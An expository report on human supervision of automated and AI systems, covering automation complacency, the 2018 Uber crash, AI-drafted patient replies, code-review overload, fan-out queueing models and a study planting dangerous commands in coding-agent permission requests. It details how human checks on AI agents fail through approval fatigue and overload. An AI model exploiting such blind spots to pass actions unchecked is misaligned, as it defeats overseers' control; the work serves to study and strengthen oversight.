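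These figures are invented, and a real reviewer's skill may change as the system does. If a better system makes subtler mistakes, she will catch fewer than 80% of them. It is also an assumption that people treat their own doubts as they treat a machine's alarms. Most warnings about a rare condition are false unless the alarm is extremely accurate, and operators commonly learn to ignore them.

### Bainbridge's argument

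A supervisor who notices a problem then has to fix it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge argued that automation makes this harder too.

She argues that designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it can't handle a situation. Watching is exhausting, and people get little practice for taking over because the machine does the routine work. The situations left to them are also unusual and demand more skill than the routine work did. Operators of a highly automated plant therefore need more training than operators who do the work by hand, even though automation seemed to make their skill less necessary.

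The problem gets worse as the machine improves, because an operator who has to take over only every few years gets out of practice.

Some parts of the argument apply to AI better than others. The doctor who edits drafts still examines patients and makes diagnoses, so she keeps practising the judgement she needs to check the drafts, even if she writes less. She can also put a bad draft aside and think, whereas a plant operator may have to act within minutes. A programmer who lets an agent write all her code is much closer to Bainbridge's operator. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that people who learn a task with AI from the beginning may never acquire the skill that an experienced person could lose.

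Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite shows only indirectly how much skill people lose. For example, they mention initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced connectivity in the brain. This does not establish that they had become worse at writing, since they may only have been doing less of the work. A convincing study would test the same people without AI before and after a period of using it, and compare them with a group that had not used it. Otherwise a change in the cases, the workload or the staff could look like a loss of skill.

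### Losing track of the situation

A person who has kept her skills may still be unable to take over if she doesn't know what is going on. Human factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which includes both perceiving the relevant facts and understanding them. People who control a process themselves pick up much of it as they work, because each action requires information and produces a response, while people who only watch have to gather it deliberately. Researchers call a person who has lost track "out of the loop".

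Programmers who supervise coding agents report becoming distant from the code they are supposed to review and having trouble finding and fixing even simple problems, according to Mitchell and colleagues. Some treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes the automated tests. These shortcuts save time, but a programmer who takes them may not learn how the program works until it breaks.

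*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) examined whether it helps to leave a person part of the task. Twelve pilots in a simulator followed a flight path, watched a set of lights and gauges, and attacked targets on the ground. They always did the first two tasks manually. In one condition, they also carried out the whole attack themselves. In a second, the computer found and identified each target, but the pilot fired the weapon. In a third, the computer carried out the whole attack.

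Pilots followed the flight path more accurately with either form of automation than without it, so handing over some work did free capacity. But they responded more slowly to the lights and gauges when the computer did all the targeting than when they fired the weapon themselves. Hancock had expected full automation to leave pilots better able to do their other tasks, and on this measure it did not. He attributes this to automation turning a task into a monitoring task. The pilots remained responsible for what the computer attacked, but they could no longer follow the state of the attack through their own actions.

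The experiment partly created the burden that it measured. Hancock told the pilots that he would ask how many targets the system had correctly destroyed, so under full automation they had to keep a mental tally. That may have slowed their responses to the gauges. It also ensured that they watched the system, which many supervisors outside a laboratory would do less faithfully. The result is only suggestive because the experiment had 12 pilots and its automated trials lasted just six minutes. It measured how the pilots did their remaining work, not how well they would have taken over the targeting after a long period of watching.

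### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

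The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself around a fixed route, with one employee in the driver's seat. Uber required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

The operator's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On the first loop of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the street where the car later hit Herzberg.

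Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The table shows the last seconds, based on the car's data and footage from its inward-facing camera. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Approaches at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
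| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Lidar classifies her as a bicycle that will stay out of the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Lidar classifies her as "other", partly in the path, and the system plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
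| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Returns control to the operator | Turns the steering wheel |

The system detected Herzberg early but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

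The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

#### The operator's attention

Her behaviour does not look like a vigilance decrement, in which a person starts out attentive and then fades, because the show began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Overload is also an unlikely explanation. The investigators ruled out fatigue and impairment, and in the last 19 minutes she had no reason to use the tablet that operators used to report events.

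The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and 73 uneventful loops could well have produced it. But camera footage and phone records show only where she looked, and the reason is unclear. She may have trusted the car, or she may have been bored and hoped nothing would go wrong. Her own account is of little help, because she told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, and the tablet's data contradict this.

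The driver had responded to an alert earlier in the trip, taking control three seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging. In the crash, the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact. A supervisor who relies on alerts to know when to look can cope only with the failures the machine detects. This makes the crash an extreme case of an omission error.

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. The estimate is based on sight lines and braking tests and seems sound for someone driving. Supervising is slightly different because Uber expected operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent. Even an attentive operator would have had to decide whether the car was about to brake by itself, which could have taken up some of the available time.

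Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, quote a 2016 email in which Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, said he had missed motorway exits while testing the company's Autopilot because he was "immersed in emails or calls". US regulators later found that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. We can't judge from such cases how common inattention is, because investigators start from crashes, but McNeill's email shows that it can affect even people who should know better.

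#### Uber's safeguards

Uber's decisions made safety depend far more on the operator's attention than necessary. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person could also have seen Herzberg, and would probably have objected to the operator watching a television show.

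Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely looked at the recordings. It kept no count of its checks and usually made them only after someone had reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. We can't estimate how many others did the same because Uber checked so little, but it had good reason to expect more cases after finding 18.

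The software's designers also faced the problem of rare errors. A car that braked hard for every apparent emergency would often have done so needlessly. They therefore made it wait one second, so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. The car gave no warning at the start of that second, so Uber was relying on the operator to notice real emergencies unprompted. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

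Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems working. In 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, emergency braking avoided the collision without the driver's help, and in the other three it cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the situation with a crash dummy on a closed course, and a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

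## Does AI assistance lighten a supervisor's work or add to it?

Uber's test driver had almost nothing to do until something went wrong, whereas people who supervise generative AI tend to have too much to do, because each output adds to what they have to read. The AI lightens their work if it saves them more effort than it takes to check and correct what it produces.

### The steps of checking

The doctor with the nauseous patient needs five steps to check a draft properly. She reads it, then recalls who the patient is, what medication the patient takes and what the patient asked. Next she looks for evidence outside the draft, for example in the chart. She then decides whether the draft is right, and corrects any errors.

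An AI draft saves a supervisor from writing a reply, but she still has to understand the context, check the evidence and make the decision, and she also has to read and correct the draft. Suppose the context, evidence and decision take 120 seconds and writing a reply takes 90. If a draft takes 30 seconds to read and, on average, 40 to correct, she needs 190 seconds with it and 210 without it, a saving of about 10%. If she skips the checks and only reads and corrects the draft, she needs 70 seconds and saves two-thirds. Most of that saving comes from not checking, which gives her a reason to skip the checks even on a quiet day.

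Checking costs much less than doing the task when an answer is hard to produce but easy to test. A programmer might spend an hour looking for the cause of a crash, but she can find out in a minute whether the AI's fix stops it. (Finding out whether the fix has broken something else may take longer.)

Checking an AI's work can take more work than doing the task when a person would have learned what she needs for the check by doing the task herself. A supervisor checking an AI summary of a 40-page contract has to read the contract to learn what the summary left out. She would have done that reading anyway to write her own summary, and now she has to read the AI's summary too. Code can pose a similar problem, because a reviewer has to work out why each part is there, which the author already knows.

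### Length, options and visible reasoning

Long AI outputs add work because they take longer to read and often have to be shortened. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 representatives at a power company's call centre in China for *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*. The assistant transcribed calls, drafted summaries and filled in forms. The representatives liked the transcript, which saved them from memorising addresses, and one used it to keep serving a customer after his headset failed. But the summaries were wordy. One representative said that one or two sentences often suffice, and that by the time she had trimmed the template, "I might've done it faster by just typing it myself".

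Qin and colleagues divide the added work into three burdens. The learning burden is the effort of adapting to the assistant's weaknesses, such as phone numbers that arrive in pieces and dialects it can't transcribe. The compliance burden comes from company rules that required representatives to verify the pre-filled forms and rewrite the AI's descriptions in standard terms. The psychological burden is mainly frustration. When the assistant produced several versions of a reply, the extra text hid what the representatives needed, which bothered them most when they were busy.

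The study did not measure time or errors, and Qin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the psychological burden rose or fell overall. Distinguishing the burdens is still useful because they call for different remedies. Better speech recognition would reduce the learning burden, but a fluent summary in the wrong terms would still need rewriting.

Checking several versions of an answer isn't necessarily several times the work of checking one. Once a doctor has found the evidence in the chart, she can use it to judge all three drafts. She still has to read and compare them, which is only worthwhile if the best is clearly better than the first. People can also ignore what they don't need. Most of the representatives disregarded the assistant's labels for customers' emotions, which often classified normal volume as anger.

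A supervisor can look for the faulty step in an AI's visible reasoning, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's reasoning is long and dense, and may not reflect what drove its actions. Reading it therefore adds to the first step of checking without replacing the search for evidence. The reasoning is more useful if it refers to something the supervisor can look up, such as a line in the chart. She still has to look it up, though, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

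An AI that marked its low-confidence statements could save more work. Suppose a draft contains 20 statements, two of them wrong, and each takes a minute to check. If the AI marks five statements, including both wrong ones, the supervisor can find both errors in five minutes instead of 20. If it marks only one of the wrong statements, a supervisor who relies on the marks will miss the other, the same omission error that Skitka's students made when their aid failed to alert them. To learn whether she can rely on the marks, the supervisor has to keep checking some unmarked statements, which reduces the time saved.

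### Reading and reply times for patient messages

Early trials of AI-drafted replies found that doctors spent more time reading and saved little or no time overall. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) studied 10,679 replies at UC San Diego Health in 2023. They randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who received none. With the drafts, reading time rose by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and replies became 17.9% longer. A 5.9% fall in reply time was not statistically significant.

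In the group that received drafts immediately, the median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. At a typical speed, a person can read about 20 words in five seconds, but two drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce contain 103 and 160 words. The doctors may have skimmed the drafts or ignored some of them. They may also have read them after clicking to start the reply, which the system would have logged as reply time. Reply time could therefore have stayed nearly the same because the doctors typed less but read more.

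The reproduced drafts also left much of the thinking to the doctors. One draft said the doctor would review a patient's records to see whether more laboratory tests were needed. The doctor reviewed them and wrote that more tests were probably unnecessary. Another draft suggested considering an X-ray or physical therapy for elbow pain. The doctor kept only the draft's first sentence, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination.

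Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found a similar trade-off in a Dutch hospital, where 100 clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. They could start from an AI draft or a blank page. The table gives median times in seconds, which don't add up across a row as averages would.

| How the clinician replied | Before starting the reply | Writing or editing | Total |
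|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Started from the draft, kept little of it | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| Started from the draft, kept 10% or more | 53 | 74 | 153 |

When clinicians had a usable draft, they spent 14 seconds less writing than when they started from a blank page, but 19 seconds more before they started the reply. The total time did not differ significantly. An unusable draft seems to have added time at both stages. In 57% of the replies that clinicians started from a draft, they kept little of it. If we treat the medians as averages, starting from the draft would save time only if clinicians kept a substantial part of it in more than about 78% of cases.

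That threshold is only a rough guide, because the clinicians chose when to use a draft and probably used drafts for different kinds of messages than those they answered from scratch. Clinicians who started from a blank page had also been shown a draft, so the study has no real comparison without AI. To remove interruptions, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues excluded cases with more than ten minutes of reading or six of writing. This may also have removed some difficult messages that required clinicians to look up a lot of information.

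Drafts may have saved time that then went into longer replies. Replies based substantially on a draft had a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for those written from scratch. Short draft-based replies, of about 35 words, took 117 seconds in total, compared with 157 seconds for replies of similar length written from scratch. The longest replies took 198 seconds. But short drafts probably answered easier questions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the AI.

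These results come from GPT-4, and newer models may do better. But the Dartmouth team tested six commercial models and still found that drafts often skipped follow-up questions. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock writes that the drafts often create more editing work than they save. That claim is too strong, because the team hasn't yet measured the time involved. According to Patient Care Online (2026), the team's own drafting method reduced editing by 26%. The effect on doctors' time will depend on whether the edits it eliminates are quick cuts or corrections that require opening the chart.

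### Wrong drafts that doctors sent

Many clinicians feel less burdened when AI drafts their replies to patients, even though the time savings are inconsistent, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that a draft may reduce the mental effort of starting a reply. Clinicians may also feel less burdened because they are checking less.

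A simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) supports this second explanation. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates reports that 80% of the doctors agreed that the drafts reduced their cognitive workload, and 75% found them safe. Yet the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. All but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics.

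If the range refers to the four drafts separately, seven to nine of the 20 doctors sent each draft unedited. Between 13 and 15 failed to deal with the errors adequately, so some must have edited a draft but left the mistake in. Employers who treat edits as proof of supervision would assume that those who did had checked the draft.

The reported relief and the missed errors may have the same cause, since a doctor who doesn't look for evidence has less to do. But the percentages describe the whole group, so they don't show whether the doctors who felt most relieved also missed the most errors. The patients were also invented, and a family doctor might spot a wrong statement about someone she has treated for years. Still, researchers who ask about workload without testing whether doctors catch errors can't tell whether supervision has become easier or doctors are just doing less of it.

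### Code review after a target to double output

In software, the person who saves time with AI often isn't the one who checks the result. Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before the code goes into the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They analysed 196,212 pull requests from a panel of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

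The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Not all of this growth is due to AI. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which compares developers with coworkers in the same months, is that using AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so they found little sign that developers had just split their work into smaller pieces.

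Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number and reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The table combines these shares with the growth in volume, counting the pull requests of early 2025 as 100. The figures are approximate.

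| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month. The number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. It seems that people had a fairly fixed capacity for close review and that the additional code received either a quick approval or no human review.

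A reviewer who approves code without commenting may still have read it closely and found nothing to add, especially if an AI reviewer had already pointed out the obvious problems. The company also began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the decline is due to its policy rather than to reviewers failing to keep up.

When people did review code the company had labelled as AI-written, it took about 20% longer than other code to go from first human review to merge, even after adjusting for size. That time includes waiting as well as work, but the AI-written pull requests also received about 9% more human comments, which suggests they required more attention from reviewers.

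The reduction in human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, nor did they follow AI-written code with bug fixes more often. Either the AI reviewers caught enough of the serious errors, or human review had not been preventing many of them. Neither measure would detect code that works now but is hard to maintain later. The company was unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools, so reviewers elsewhere may face a smaller increase.

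Studies of public code repositories give mixed results. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate for those with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by people with AI were closed without explicit review, and faster than others. This is consistent with the longer reviews in He and colleagues' study, because unreviewed code can go through quickly.

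Automated review also gives people something new to check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. A comment may save them work by pointing to a faulty line, or waste their time with a false alarm. Also, 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. That speeds up the second step of checking, but an AI's explanation of AI-written code may repeat the mistake in the code. Developers still need evidence from elsewhere, such as a test they understand or the original requirements.

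### More tasks in the time saved

AI can make each task easier and still leave people with more work. If each task takes a third less time but an employee takes on 50% more tasks, she works as long as before, and any tasks beyond that lengthen her day.

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied AI use at a US technology company with about 200 employees. They visited two days a week between April and December 2025 and held about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. Their Harvard Business Review article, as quoted in disassociated's *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken* (2026), reports that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Willison (2026) quotes a passage describing employees who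 wrote code by hand while an AI generated another version, and who revived postponed tasks because the AI could work on them in the background.

This is good evidence of how AI can lead people to take on more work, but not of how often it does. Ranganathan and Ye describe the research as still in progress, and it covers a single company, with no comparison group of similar employees who didn't use AI. Employees may also have welcomed some of the extra work. Either way, those who let an AI work on an old task in the background eventually have to check the result, so their supervisory work can grow even if nobody assigns them more.

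*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who did most of their work on a computer. On average, they estimated that AI automation saved them 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours a week on the extra work the report calls "botsitting", including 2.3 hours giving the AI context, 2.2 hours supervising its output and 1.7 hours debugging.

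The survey comes from the Work AI Institute, which belongs to Glean, a workplace AI company. Glean sells software that connects AI to a company's own information, so it has an interest in the finding that missing context takes up the most time. Ranganathan also co-authored the survey, so it isn't fully independent of the Berkeley study.

Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* concludes that more than half of the 11 hours respondents said AI saved them goes to other work. That would leave a net saving of 4.6 hours, but if respondents had already deducted this work from their estimates, the net saving is still 11. People also find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that workers notice a considerable amount of checking and repair than of how many hours AI saves them.

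People who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for people who reported the least benefit. The extra checking may have improved their results, or they may have used AI for more valuable work that needed more checking.

### When the load falls, rises or moves

A supervisor's load is most likely to fall if she can check an output faster than she could produce it, most outputs need little correction, and her employer doesn't fill the time she saves with more tasks. It also helps if she can choose when to use the AI. The call-centre transcript met several of these conditions, since representatives could look at it when they needed an address and ignore it otherwise.

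A supervisor's load rises when the AI produces material that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied 75 health professionals in New York whose system drafted a reply to every patient message, although 80% of the messages received no response. The professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%, but improving the drafts doesn't help when a message needs no reply. Letting professionals request a draft with a button would avoid the unneeded drafts, but it would add a click and a short wait.

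When one person uses AI and another checks the result, the load moves to the checker. A doctor who edits AI drafts herself notices when they are too long and can stop using them. A programmer who submits long AI-written code saves herself time, but a colleague has to read it. In Glean's survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked. Whoever receives such work has to rebuild the context without the author's help. An employer who wants to know whether AI saves time has to count the reviewers' hours as well as the authors'.

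Some of the load may move to patients, who have to read the longer replies that drafts encourage. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues warn that a very long message can overwhelm patients or obscure important advice.

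## How many AI systems can one person supervise?

One person can supervise several AI systems if each can work alone for a while between checks. Robotics researchers call the number of robots one operator can control "fan-out". *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), a study of people controlling large groups of simple robots, describes an early estimate of fan-out by Olsen and Wood. They divided the time a robot can work unattended by the time the operator has to spend on it.

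### The fan-out estimate

Suppose a programmer supervises coding agents that each work for 12 minutes and then need a 3-minute check. While one agent works, she has time to check four others. Counting the first agent as well, she can supervise five:

fan-out = (time unattended ÷ time per check) + 1 = 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5

With five agents, she spends the whole hour checking, and she can keep up only if they need her one after another. Olsen and Wood's approximation doesn't add 1, so it would give four agents.

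Each agent takes up 3 of every 15 minutes, or 20% of her time. This share is called robot attention demand, and fan-out is 100% divided by it. In *Plan or not* (2014), people worked remotely with a robot on a search-and-rescue task. The estimated fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan, which means it needed about 43% of a person's time, and 1.66 for one that couldn't, which needed about 60%. Planning would therefore let one person run two robots instead of one.

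In Olsen and Wood's tests with simulated robots, adding more than about eight brought diminishing returns, though they suspected that this number depends heavily on the task. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes an interface for a single supervisor of a robot team. The supervisor's tasks grew in proportion to the number of robots, and the interface listed the four closest in time. With more robots this list became inefficient, especially when the supervisor had to postpone some tasks and do others out of order. A different interface might have handled more robots.

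The estimate treats the length of a check as fixed, but an AI agent that works for longer usually leaves more to check. If the unattended time rises from 12 to 48 minutes and the length of each check rises from 3 to 12 minutes, the fan-out is still five. Greater autonomy therefore lets one person supervise more agents only if checking time grows more slowly than unattended time. An agent can also make a mistake and keep working, so it may not be safe for the programmer to leave it alone until it next asks for her attention.

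According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds in early 2026 before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. If each check took 30 seconds, the fan-out would be 2.5 agents per person. One run in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as three months earlier. Newer models designed for long tasks have probably lengthened these runs since.

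### Requests that arrive at random

Two agents may need the programmer at the same moment, so one has to wait. If each check takes 3 minutes on average, she can do 20 an hour. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, when *r* requests arrive per hour, each takes an average of 60 / (20 − *r*) minutes, including the wait.

| Requests per hour | Share of her time spent checking | Average time per request, including the wait |
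|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes |

At 16 requests an hour, she has an average of 12 minutes an hour to spare, but a request that needs 3 minutes of her attention takes 15 minutes to complete, including the wait. At 18 requests an hour, this rises to 30 minutes, and at 20 or more, the queue grows without limit. A manager who sees that she is idle for a fifth of her time might reasonably give her another agent without expecting requests to take so much longer.

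The model assumes that requests arrive at random, that many checks are short and a few are long, and that new requests keep coming however many are waiting. The last assumption fits messages from patients, who don't know how many others have written, better than requests from coding agents, which often stop while they wait for an answer.

If five agents do stop after each request, and each works for 12 minutes on average with timing that is still random, they would send the programmer about 16 requests an hour and again keep her busy 80% of the time. Each request would take less than 7 minutes on average, including the wait, instead of 15, because a stopped agent sends no further requests. But on average, nearly two of the five agents would be stopped. The first agent would complete four rounds of work and checking an hour, while a sixth would add only 1.6 rounds to the total and an eighth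 about 0.6. This resembles the diminishing returns in Olsen and Wood's tests.

The model also assumes that the programmer always works at the same speed. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) object to this assumption in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*. Their example is a technician on a submarine who watches for cyberattacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices while keeping track of nearby vessels. In a crowded passage he has less attention for security alerts, although that is when an intrusion could do the most damage. They propose estimating his workload from the submarine's data, such as its depth and the number of vessels around it, but haven't tested whether this predicts how well he reviews alerts.

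A small loss of speed can have a large effect when a supervisor is already busy. If distraction lengthens the programmer's checks from 3 minutes to 4, she can do only 15 an hour. With 16 requests arriving each hour, her backlog will keep growing. The same happens if she needs an extra minute after each switch to remember what an agent was doing.

She can escape the overload by checking less thoroughly. If she cuts each check to one minute, 16 requests take up only 27% of her time, and each takes less than a minute and a half, including the wait. Her performance improves on every measure her employer is likely to track. But a minute may be long enough to read a request and too short to look for evidence that it is safe. Overload can therefore lead her to approve requests without really checking them, even if she trusts the agents no more than before.

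People can also leave requests unanswered. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Vectra AI, a security company, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. Unlike an ignored alert, an ignored permission request holds up an agent's work, so approving it is the quickest way for a programmer in a hurry to get rid of it.

### Developers who run several agents

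*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies Sheridan's framework of supervisory control, an account of how people direct automated machines, to developers who use coding agents. The comparison with robots is useful but limited, because robot operators rarely have to read what their machines write. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. An average adult reads about 5. A single agent can therefore write six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read, so she has to choose what to skip even when she supervises only one.

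Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers from their own research organisation who regularly ran several agents at once. Eight usually ran three. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who had spread small, separate problems across 20 cloud sessions. They typically started a second agent to fill the time spent waiting for the first. One developer, who ran five or six, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it.

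These developers most often missed an agent's questions and errors, the two signals that needed an immediate response. They would return to a session and find it had been stuck for some time. In a real queue, an agent's wait therefore includes the time before the supervisor notices that the agent is waiting. Ten of the 14 arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance, but some shrank the windows so much that they could easily overlook details.

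Switching between agents also caused problems. After concentrating on one window, one developer couldn't remember or even find the instructions given to the agent in another. Seven developers kept written logs of the work and decisions in each session, partly to avoid this. Another let agents work on overlapping parts of the same code and found that reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Developers usually avoided this by giving agents tasks that didn't touch the same files, so the number of agents they could use also depended on how many such tasks there were.

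Running three agents is the developers' habit, not a measured limit on how many they can supervise. The interviews don't show how many errors they missed with three or would have missed with one. Long and colleagues also recruited people with extensive experience of working this way, which leaves out anyone who tried it and gave up.

The team then built a tool that plans which tasks can run at the same time, keeps a record of each session and flags agents that need input. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at peak. They also reported switching less and needing less effort to keep track of the agents. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tool probably helped them notice requests and recall their context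 faster, but they still had to judge the code. A supervisor who takes on an extra agent because of such a tool will have more code to judge.

### Permission requests

Coding agents can delete files, install software or send data elsewhere, so many ask for permission before they act. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an undated Anthropic article, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. In both articles, Anthropic attributes the high rate partly to approval fatigue from so many requests. Both articles also promote a feature that replaces most requests with an automated check, so Anthropic has an interest in showing that people are poor at reviewing them.

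A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve carelessly. If an agent sends 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, someone who examines each one and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99%, while someone who refuses 30 at random approves 97%.

| Supervisor | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines each request | 20 of 990 | 10 of 10 | 97% |
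| Refuses 30 at random | 29.7 of 990 | 0.3 of 10 | 97% |

The two supervisors have identical approval rates, even though the first stops every dangerous action and the second stops almost none. If dangerous requests are much rarer than 1 in 100, even a perfect supervisor should approve nearly everything.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. *Trustworthy agents* explains that Plan Mode lets users review and edit an agent's intended steps before it starts. So the same population of users does push back on some things. But a plan offers much more to disagree with than a command to run a test, and users may reject one simply because they prefer a different approach. The gap between 3% and 39% could mean that people read plans more carefully, that plans more often need changing, or both.

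#### Planted commands

Researchers can directly measure how carefully people review requests by planting some that they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

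This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97% figure. It may still exaggerate the problem, because the testers were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. They might have hesitated to approve a request to delete their own company's database.

Refusals also became rarer in longer sessions. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been fast clickers from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why about 83% approved the command early in a session. They may have brought a habit of approving requests from their everyday work, or never thought the requests were worth reading.

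Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about auto mode, which replaces those prompts, particularly about how well it protects against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Independent confirmation of the figures for human reviewers would also be useful.

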